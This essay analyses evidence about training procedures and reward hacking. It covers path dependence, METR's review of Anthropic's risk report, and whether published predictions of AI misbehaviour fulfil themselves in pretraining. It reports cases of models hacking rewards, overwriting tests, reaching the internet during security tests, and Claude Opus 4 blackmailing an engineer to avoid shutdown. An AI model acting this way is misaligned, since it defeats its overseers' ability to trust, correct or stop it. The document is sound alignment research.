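A single model is enough to show what a procedure does if all its runs end the same way, but if each run is like the toss of a fair coin, the first model's result doesn't help predict the second's.

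More models provide more evidence if their runs are independent. If two such models both hack, the likelihood ratio for 0.9 over 0.1 is 81 to 1. But if the developer ran deterministic software twice with the same seed, the second model is a copy of the first, and the ratio is still 9 to 1. For runs that share a pretrained model or an order of training examples, the ratio may be between these two values.

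How people learn about a hacking model also affects its value as evidence. Suppose a company trains 20 models and announces only that at least one of them hacks. This outcome is practically certain if the run probability is 0.9, but its probability is still 88% if the run probability is 0.1. The announcement is therefore only 1.14 times as likely under 0.9 as under 0.1. Many AI incidents become public because someone noticed something unusual, so they are more like this announcement than like a result from a randomly chosen model.

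Counting the cases without incidents helps to correct for this. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It later found the fourth, the one by Opus 4.6, in a set of records that the search had missed. Even with the totals, the data are mainly about how often particular models misbehave.

### Path dependence

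The similarity between training runs is part of a wider debate among alignment researchers about *path dependence*, which is how sensitive a finished model's behaviour is to the details of its training. Suppose a model can acquire one of two incompatible habits, hacking or honest problem-solving, and small differences early in training determine which appears first. If path dependence is high, the first habit persists. Developers can then inspect a half-trained model and expect what they find to hold for the finished one, and an early correction is likely to last. But different runs may end differently, so one finished model is weak evidence about the training procedure.

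If path dependence is low, later training overwrites whichever behavior came first, so all the finished models behave alike and one of them is good evidence about the rest. But a check halfway through training may be useless, because the behavior it found may later be overwritten.

This picture places all procedures on a single scale, where the more runs agree, the less predictable they are from the middle of training. An objection is that the two can vary separately. Runs with different seeds may mostly agree even when a small change to the procedure would alter the result. For example, language models of many sizes develop *induction heads*, components that continue patterns from earlier in a text, at around the same point in training, but the timing seems to be very sensitive to how the model represents the positions of words.

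Recent experiments support the objection. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, all the seeds gave the same result at the largest step sizes, but a smaller step size reversed that result for tricks that worked on only one problem.

The arithmetic experiment by Feng and colleagues also fits poorly on the single scale of path dependence. Runs with different seeds gave widely different results, which looks like high path dependence. But some runs continued from the same saved state also gave widely different results, so the state of a model midway through training sometimes predicted its final state poorly. The image classifiers studied by Kwok and colleagues fit the standard picture of high path dependence much better, because small changes mattered at the start of training and far less soon afterwards.

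Asking how path-dependent one procedure is for one behaviour is therefore more useful than asking about AI training in general. The distinction between seeds and small changes matters for forecasts because developers seldom repeat a procedure exactly. The next model usually has new data, a new starting model or different settings. If ten runs with different seeds produce the same behaviour, that supports a forecast about an eleventh run of the same procedure, but it supports a forecast about the company's next product only if the behaviour also persists when the procedure changes.

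### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A recent assessment of frontier models combines both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. It covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, "Model 2". One of its central claims is that severe misalignment which is *pervasive*, meaning that it appears across a wide range of situations, is very unlikely to have gone undetected. The company offers four grounds for this claim, and also relies on the models' limited abilities and on its own safeguards:

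| Ground | What it is evidence about | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Related procedures | The new models' training was similar, and staff would have noticed misalignment in the old models |
| Experiments that deliberately trained misaligned models | What training can produce | Ordinary training does not have the same effect by accident |
| The training processes of the covered models | The procedure | Misalignment would have shown itself during training |
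| The alignment assessment | The models themselves | The models do not hide misalignment when they recognise a test |
| Limited ability to act covertly | The models themselves | The tests reveal the models' full abilities |
| Monitoring and other safeguards | The setting in which people use the models | The safeguards would catch harmful actions in time |

Anthropic's previous report, the February *Risk Report* (2026), had a similar structure. It put experience with prior models and the incentives of training under "prior expectations", and covered the alignment assessment separately. The prior expectations correspond to the starting odds in the worked example, and the alignment assessment to the audit.

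The listed grounds are less independent than they appear, because experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment are both reassuring only if the models can't conceal misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities. The inference from earlier models also depends on the choice of reference class. Mowshowitz accepts that undetected pervasive misalignment, as Anthropic defines it, is very unlikely, but only on the assumption that Model 2 resembles other Claude models.

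He is less convinced that Anthropic would notice a problem. The company did not notice that its models had access to the real internet in about 141,000 test attempts until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The definition of "pervasive" also leaves out a model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Anthropic covers such cases in a separate claim about context-dependent misalignment, and it is less confident in that claim.

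Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without access to the company's models or training records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

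Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. So they accepted Anthropic's conclusion about these models without accepting that its training procedure reliably produces safe models.

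This makes their agreement hard to extend to later models. If METR had found strong evidence that Anthropic's procedure rarely produces misaligned models, that evidence would give some reason for confidence in the next model from a similar procedure. A limit on what Mythos 5 and Model 2 can do gives no such reason for confidence in a more capable model. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

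## Whether a prediction about an untrained system can be false when it is made

Developers train language models on internet text, some of which predicts how language models will behave. If a model becomes more likely to hack its reward because its training data contained predictions of reward hacking, those predictions helped make themselves true. Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The original definition requires the prophecy to be false at first, a condition that is hard to apply to a prediction about a model nobody has trained yet.

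### Merton's bank

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, introduces self-fulfilling prophecies with a story set in 1932. A rumour spreads that the flourishing Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation", which leads people to act in ways that make it come true. The requirement that the prophecy be false at first is the *false-belief condition*.

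The condition matters to Merton because anyone who spread the rumour can later mistakenly cite the failed bank as proof that they were right all along. His main example is racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many Black workers with little work except strikebreaking. His evidence that the exclusion came first is that Black strikebreakers almost disappeared from industries where unions had admitted Black workers.

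The rumour about the bank can be a claim about the present or about the future. "The bank is insolvent" is false on Wednesday morning. "The bank will collapse" is, on Ockham's view, already true when the first depositor says it, because the bank does later collapse. The false-belief condition therefore makes sense only for a claim about how things already are. "The next model will hack its reward" is a claim about the future, and it has no present-tense counterpart, because before training there is no model to be honest or dishonest.

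### Beliefs about something with no earlier state

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, discusses this difficulty and credits it to Miller (1961) and Krishna (1971). Suppose police attack an unruly crowd because they expect violence, and the crowd fights back. It may make no sense to ask whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand. Biggs asks instead what would have happened if the police had shown restraint. If the crowd would have dispersed without violence, the police's belief helped to create the violence, whether or not the belief was false at the start. He therefore calls such beliefs "false or arbitrary". A belief is arbitrary if a different belief could have replaced it and led to a different result.

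His full test has two parts. First, someone believes that a thing has some property, acts on the belief, and thereby gives the thing that property. Second, if the person had held a different belief, the thing would have turned out to match that belief instead. In training, this means that documents predicting reward hacking must produce a model that hacks, and that documents predicting honest work would have produced an honest one. Applying the test doesn't require saying what the model was like before it existed.

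Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the process and think the belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so the convention doesn't count as a self-fulfilling prophecy. By the same standard, predictions of reward hacking would stop being self-fulfilling prophecies once everyone involved understood their effect, even if they still caused just as much hacking. This is awkward for anyone mainly interested in the models. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy more simply, as a prediction that "somehow brings about its own truth", with no condition that the prediction be false at first or that anyone misunderstand the process.

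It is also unclear whether a language model can take part in a self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton thought that such prophecies occur only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues that they require agents who react to a belief, and that these agents happen to be human. In his example, a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear, and reports on the prediction itself bring the total up to that number. Harel excludes this case because no editor had to believe the prediction. On his account, training would count only if the model comes to believe what it reads and acts on that belief, and whether language models do this is disputed.

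*A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) calls a prediction *strongly reflexive* if publishing it is enough to switch it from false to true or from true to false, and *weakly reflexive* if publishing it changes the probability of the predicted event. The weak definition avoids the question of whether the prediction was false when it was made. It suits training well because it only requires comparing the event's probability in a training run with and without publication.

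### The same training with and without the prediction

If the outcome of a run is open, a model-level prediction may be neither true nor false when someone makes it, and then it can't satisfy the false-belief condition. Todd's view, by contrast, makes every prediction about an open outcome false, so "the model will hack" and "the model will be clean" both satisfy the condition, and the condition no longer identifies anything unusual.

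A process-level claim can be plainly false when someone makes it. Suppose the claim is that most runs of a company's planned training will yield hacking models. We can compare the run probability when the training data include this prediction with the run probability when they don't. The numbers here are invented:

| Case | Run probability without the prediction | Run probability with it | Extra hacking models expected in 100 runs |
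|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Merton's case | 0.1 | 0.7 | 60 |
| Mixed case | 0.5 | 0.7 | 20 |

If the predicted behavior has a probability of 0.7 whether or not developers include the prediction in training, the prediction describes a tendency that the training would produce anyway, perhaps because the checker accepts a trick that works on many prompts. If including the prediction raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7, the prediction is false of the original training and becomes true once developers include it.

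If a prediction raises the proportion of runs that yield hacking models from 0.5 to 0.7, whether it meets the false-belief condition depends on its wording. "Most runs yield hacking models" meets the condition because it is narrowly false at 0.5, which is not more than half. "At least 40% of runs yield hacking models" does not, because it was already true. Under either wording, the prediction adds 20 hacking models per 100 runs, and a developer would want to know about that increase.

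In each of the three cases, about 70 models in 100 hack once the prediction is in the data, so counting them can't show which case is real. Kopec makes the general point with likelihood ratios. Suppose we want to know whether the prediction is accurate or an example of Merton's case. If the data include the prediction, a model has a 0.7 probability of hacking on both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and a hacking model is no evidence for either. If developers remove the prediction and the next model still hacks, the ratio is 0.7 to 0.1, or 7 to 1 in favour of the prediction being accurate.

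Publishing a forecast can strengthen or weaken the evidence from its success. In Kopec's examples of an election with three voters, a forecaster's success favours the underlying theory by 3 to 1 if nobody hears the forecast. If the voters hear it, the ratio depends on how they react. It can rise to 4, fall to 2, or fall below 1, in which case success counts against the theory.

### Which procedure the prediction describes

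A training procedure includes its training data, so adding the prediction to the data changes the procedure. It is then unclear whether the prediction is about the original procedure or the changed one.

Suppose a researcher publishes a claim on Monday that a company's next training procedure tends to produce hacking models. The company's software is certain to collect this text on Wednesday, and training starts on Friday. The run probability is 0.1 without the text and 0.7 with it. If the researcher means the procedure that the company will actually run, the claim is already true on Monday, because the training data is certain to include the text. The claim is true only because the researcher published it, but it was never false, so the false-belief condition fails.

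A rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent is false for some hours, until enough depositors have withdrawn their money to make it true. The training procedure that the company will run never goes through a stage in which a prediction about it is false before becoming true.

| What Monday's prediction is about | Its truth on Monday | Is the false-belief condition satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| The planned procedure, with the data as they stood before publication | False | Yes |
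| The procedure the company will run, if it is certain to collect the text | True | No |
| The procedure the company will run, if it may or may not collect the text | Not settled | Only on a view, such as Todd's, that counts unsettled predictions as false |
| The next model, if the outcome of the run is open | Not settled | The same |

One way to repair the definition is to require that the prediction *would have been* false if nobody had published it. This is close to Biggs's test. Harel discusses a similar condition, the first of four that the philosopher Roger Buck proposed in 1963, which requires that the prediction's truth value would have been different if its publication had been different. With the repaired definition, the first two rows of the table get the same verdict, since the run probability without the text is 0.1 in both.

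The repaired condition also keeps most of what Merton wanted from the original. Observers of the finished models may still credit the researcher with insight into reward hacking, when in fact the claim is true because it was published. They would be mistaken about why the claim is true, and they can make this mistake even if the claim was true from the start.

The natural fix for predictions about individual models is to compare probabilities, as Kopec does. The text raises the chance that the next model will hack from 0.1 to 0.7, which makes the prediction weakly self-fulfilling. This comparison doesn't require deciding whether the prediction had a truth value on Monday, or whether this particular model would have hacked without the text.

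### Pretraining on documents about AI

Only an experiment can show whether real training data have such an effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct one, which compared language models with 6.9 billion weights that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text. The filtered model learned from the same text without documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. Two other models learned from the unfiltered text plus invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the training text. One model's invented documents showed AI behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed it behaving well.

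The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. Some of the scenarios matched the invented documents, while others came from a textbook for which the researchers had written none. They also tested the models again after post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, without a system prompt for the models after post-training:

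| Training data | Matching scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Matching scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Negative documents only in the last tenth of training | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Negative documents only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |

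These figures are rates of behaviour in individual models, not probabilities across training runs. The published error bars cover variation across eight ways of wording and ordering the questions. They do not cover differences between runs, because Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training with other seeds and had only one run per condition.

This matters most for the rise from 45% to 51%. The rise is larger than variation between wordings would explain, but it might not have appeared with another seed, and there was no rise on the textbook scenarios. The evidence that the late negative documents had an effect is better. Those models started from the same pretrained weights as the unfiltered one, so luck in pretraining can't explain why they chose badly so much more often.

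The effect of the positive documents is the most convincing. The researchers trained six models with them, varying the timing and the filtering, and each model made misaligned choices in at most about 9% of matching scenarios. The six procedures differed and some of the models shared earlier training, but chance is unlikely to have produced such a large fall every time. However, the documents closely resembled the test scenarios, and models trained instead on long fictional stories about good AI companions improved much less.

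The fall from 45% to 31% after filtering is harder to attribute to the removal of predictions of bad behaviour, because the filter took out nearly everything about AI, including neutral and favourable text. Those predictions may account for only part of the change.

Post-training partly reversed the order. The model that had read negative documents throughout ended at 27%, below the unfiltered model's 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. By contrast, models given negative documents late still ended up worse than the unfiltered one.

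Because of this reversal, the two tests for a self-fulfilling prophecy give different results. Biggs's test compares a prediction with a contrary one. After post-training, the rate was 27% with negative documents throughout training and 13% with positive ones, as the test requires. Kopec's definition compares publishing a prediction with not publishing it. Adding negative documents lowered the rate from 35% to 27%, so by this definition they were slightly self-defeating. The eight-point gap is between single runs and may not replicate, but the two tests could give different results in any such experiment. Anyone who claims that some text caused misalignment should therefore specify what the model would have read in its place.

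### Documents that describe reward hacking

The experiment closest to the prediction "the next model will hack its reward" is in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues. They continued training several pretrained models on invented documents about Claude. One set described a Claude that often hacks its reward, and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of hacking. In the largest model of one series, the first set raised the rate of hacking on office-style tasks from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. In a separate Haiku model, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%.

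The false-belief condition is easier to apply here because the pretrained models already existed. The statement that Claude often hacks its reward was false of a model that did so 4.7% of the time. It was only somewhat less false after retraining, when the model hacked in about one response out of eleven. The test for hacking was also loose, since an ordinary response could meet some of the criteria, for example by using pretentious language.

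The result passes Biggs's test in the two models just described, since opposite documents had opposite effects. Two models in the series were exceptions. One did not hack more after reading that Claude hacks, and the researchers could not explain why. The other, the smallest in the series, did not hack less after reading that Claude never does, perhaps because it often failed to give a coherent answer.

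More realistic post-training removed the most serious effects. Before it, a Haiku model trained on text about hacking tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of texts. Afterwards, the rate was zero or statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small increases in milder hacking remained, though some may have been noise.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models until they showed almost no sign of reasoning about reward, then used reinforcement learning to train them in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. All the models hacked more, but those that had been trained on documents saying that Claude hacks reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents had apparently affected the models in a way that ordinary tests did not detect before reinforcement learning.

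Documents could change a model's starting probability of trying a hack by too little to notice and still make a large difference to whether it tries the hack during a run. In the earlier example, a model with a starting probability of one in a million had about a 39% chance of trying the hack at least once during the run. If documents doubled the starting probability, that chance would rise to about 63%. Whether this happens in commercial training is unknown.

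Recent results suggest that later training can also override what a model has learned from reading. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about a charter for allocating trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%.

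The model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. This complicates Harel's requirement of a belief, since a model can repeat and approve what it has read without acting on it. In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. If predictions of reward hacking lose their influence as easily, the rewards will usually matter more than the predictions.

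*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could keep a model that learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways. About 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find flaws in their training environments. The documents did not prevent the other misalignment.

### The dispute over self-fulfilling misalignment

Tice and colleagues take the term *self-fulfilling misalignment* from Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who proposed in 2025 that text about misaligned AI might make the models trained on it less aligned. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

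The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has replied to critics who say that publishing such scenarios could cause the behaviour they describe. It argues mainly that post-training matters far more than pretraining. Claude behaves much more like the assistant its developers trained than like the robots of science fiction, and unintended behaviour such as flattery usually comes from what post-training rewarded. The group accepts that Hu and colleagues' experiment found a real effect, but points out that the documents were unusually prominent in training and that post-training removed most of the effect.

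The results of Tice and colleagues support part of this reply. Negative documents had their smallest effect when the researchers spread them throughout training, as ordinary internet text is, and a much larger effect when they came at the end. But positive documents had a lasting effect even when spread throughout, so pretraining text isn't always a minor influence. The experiment's post-training also didn't include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a type of training the AI Futures Project expects to become more important.

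Evidence on the other side comes from tests in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, threatening to expose an engineer's secrets to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concludes that this happened largely because post-training had failed to remove something learned in pretraining, rather than because it had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. At the time, most of the company's alignment training was ordinary chat, without the tools that the models had in the tests. So post-training may outweigh earlier influences in the situations it covers but leave them in place elsewhere.

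According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic went further and attributed the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The published experiments support this less well than the claim about pretraining in general. Documents about Claude's principles, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This shows that good examples can help without establishing that bad ones caused the problem, since a model could also learn about threats and self-preservation from text about people.

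The AI Futures Project also argues that one more scenario would make little difference. A rough calculation supports this. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of negative documents in pretraining and saw a rise of six percentage points. A scenario of 50,000 tokens is a hundred-thousandth of that, so if the effect were proportional, it would add 0.00006 points. The real effect could be larger if many people copy and discuss the scenario, or if a model identifies with the particular AI in it. The AI Futures Project mentions the second possibility but doubts that its story will be accurate enough.

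The calculation shows only that no single text matters much. Similarly, one depositor's withdrawal usually doesn't ruin a bank, but all the withdrawals in a bank run together do. If predictions of misalignment are self-fulfilling, the whole body of writing makes them so, and no single author can prevent that by staying silent. This is a good reason to change the training data instead. The AI Futures Project recommends that developers leave misalignment scenarios out or add stories of AIs behaving well, as Turner has also suggested.

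A prediction can also come true through people's decisions, as in Merton's own examples, even if no model reads it. The discussion thread *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggests the essay *Situational Awareness*, which may have encouraged the AI race it described. For reward hacking, suppose a developer plans to replace a flawed checker with a strict one, but reads that models will game any checker and so keeps the flawed one. The plan's run probability was 0.1 before the change and 0.7 after it. The prediction that this developer's training would produce hacking models was false of the original plan, and the developer made it true by acting on it.

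### Predictions that defeat themselves

People who read a prediction can also act to prevent what it describes. Merton calls a prediction that fails for this reason a "suicidal prophecy". In Buck's standard example, which Harel quotes, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers who believe the forecast plant other crops, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

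Suppose a researcher reports that each run of a training procedure has a 0.7 probability of producing a model that hacks. The developer then replaces the procedure's flawed checker, which lowers the probability to 0.1, and the next model does not hack. A prediction that this model would hack has failed, possibly because the developer took it seriously. But the report was about the procedure with the flawed checker, which nobody has run. The report can still be true, and it was useful because the developer believed it and replaced the checker.

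Harel similarly distinguishes general theories, such as "All ravens are black," from the specific predictions scientists deduce from them, such as "The next raven John sees will be black." A single white raven refutes that theory, but a run probability of 0.7 can still be correct if one run produces a clean model.

The blackmail tests may be a real case of a prediction about untrained models that turned out to be false. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of test runs. Anthropic published the result, changed its safety training, and reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Someone who predicted from the first results that later models would also blackmail people was wrong, but the results still describe what the earlier training produced.

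Training can more easily falsify a prediction about one test than a prediction about behaviour in general. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A forecast that Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail in the test would therefore have been wrong, even though a forecast of misaligned behaviour elsewhere would have been correct.

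A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction to a forecast. Suppose the developer improves the checker in proportion to the published forecast *x*, so that the run probability becomes 0.7 − 0.6*x*. A forecast of 0.7 would be wrong, because it would lower the run probability to 0.28. A forecast of 0.4375 would be right, because 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.4375 = 0.4375. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that an accurate public forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast and stay within fixed limits.

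If the developer's reaction is abrupt, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose the developer replaces the checker only when the forecast is above 0.5. A forecast above 0.5 then lowers the run probability to 0.1, and any other forecast leaves it at 0.7, so every published number is wrong. Harel likewise concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in some cases. The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving a separate run probability for each procedure, 0.7 with the flawed checker and 0.1 with the strict one, because the developer's choice between them can't make either statement false.
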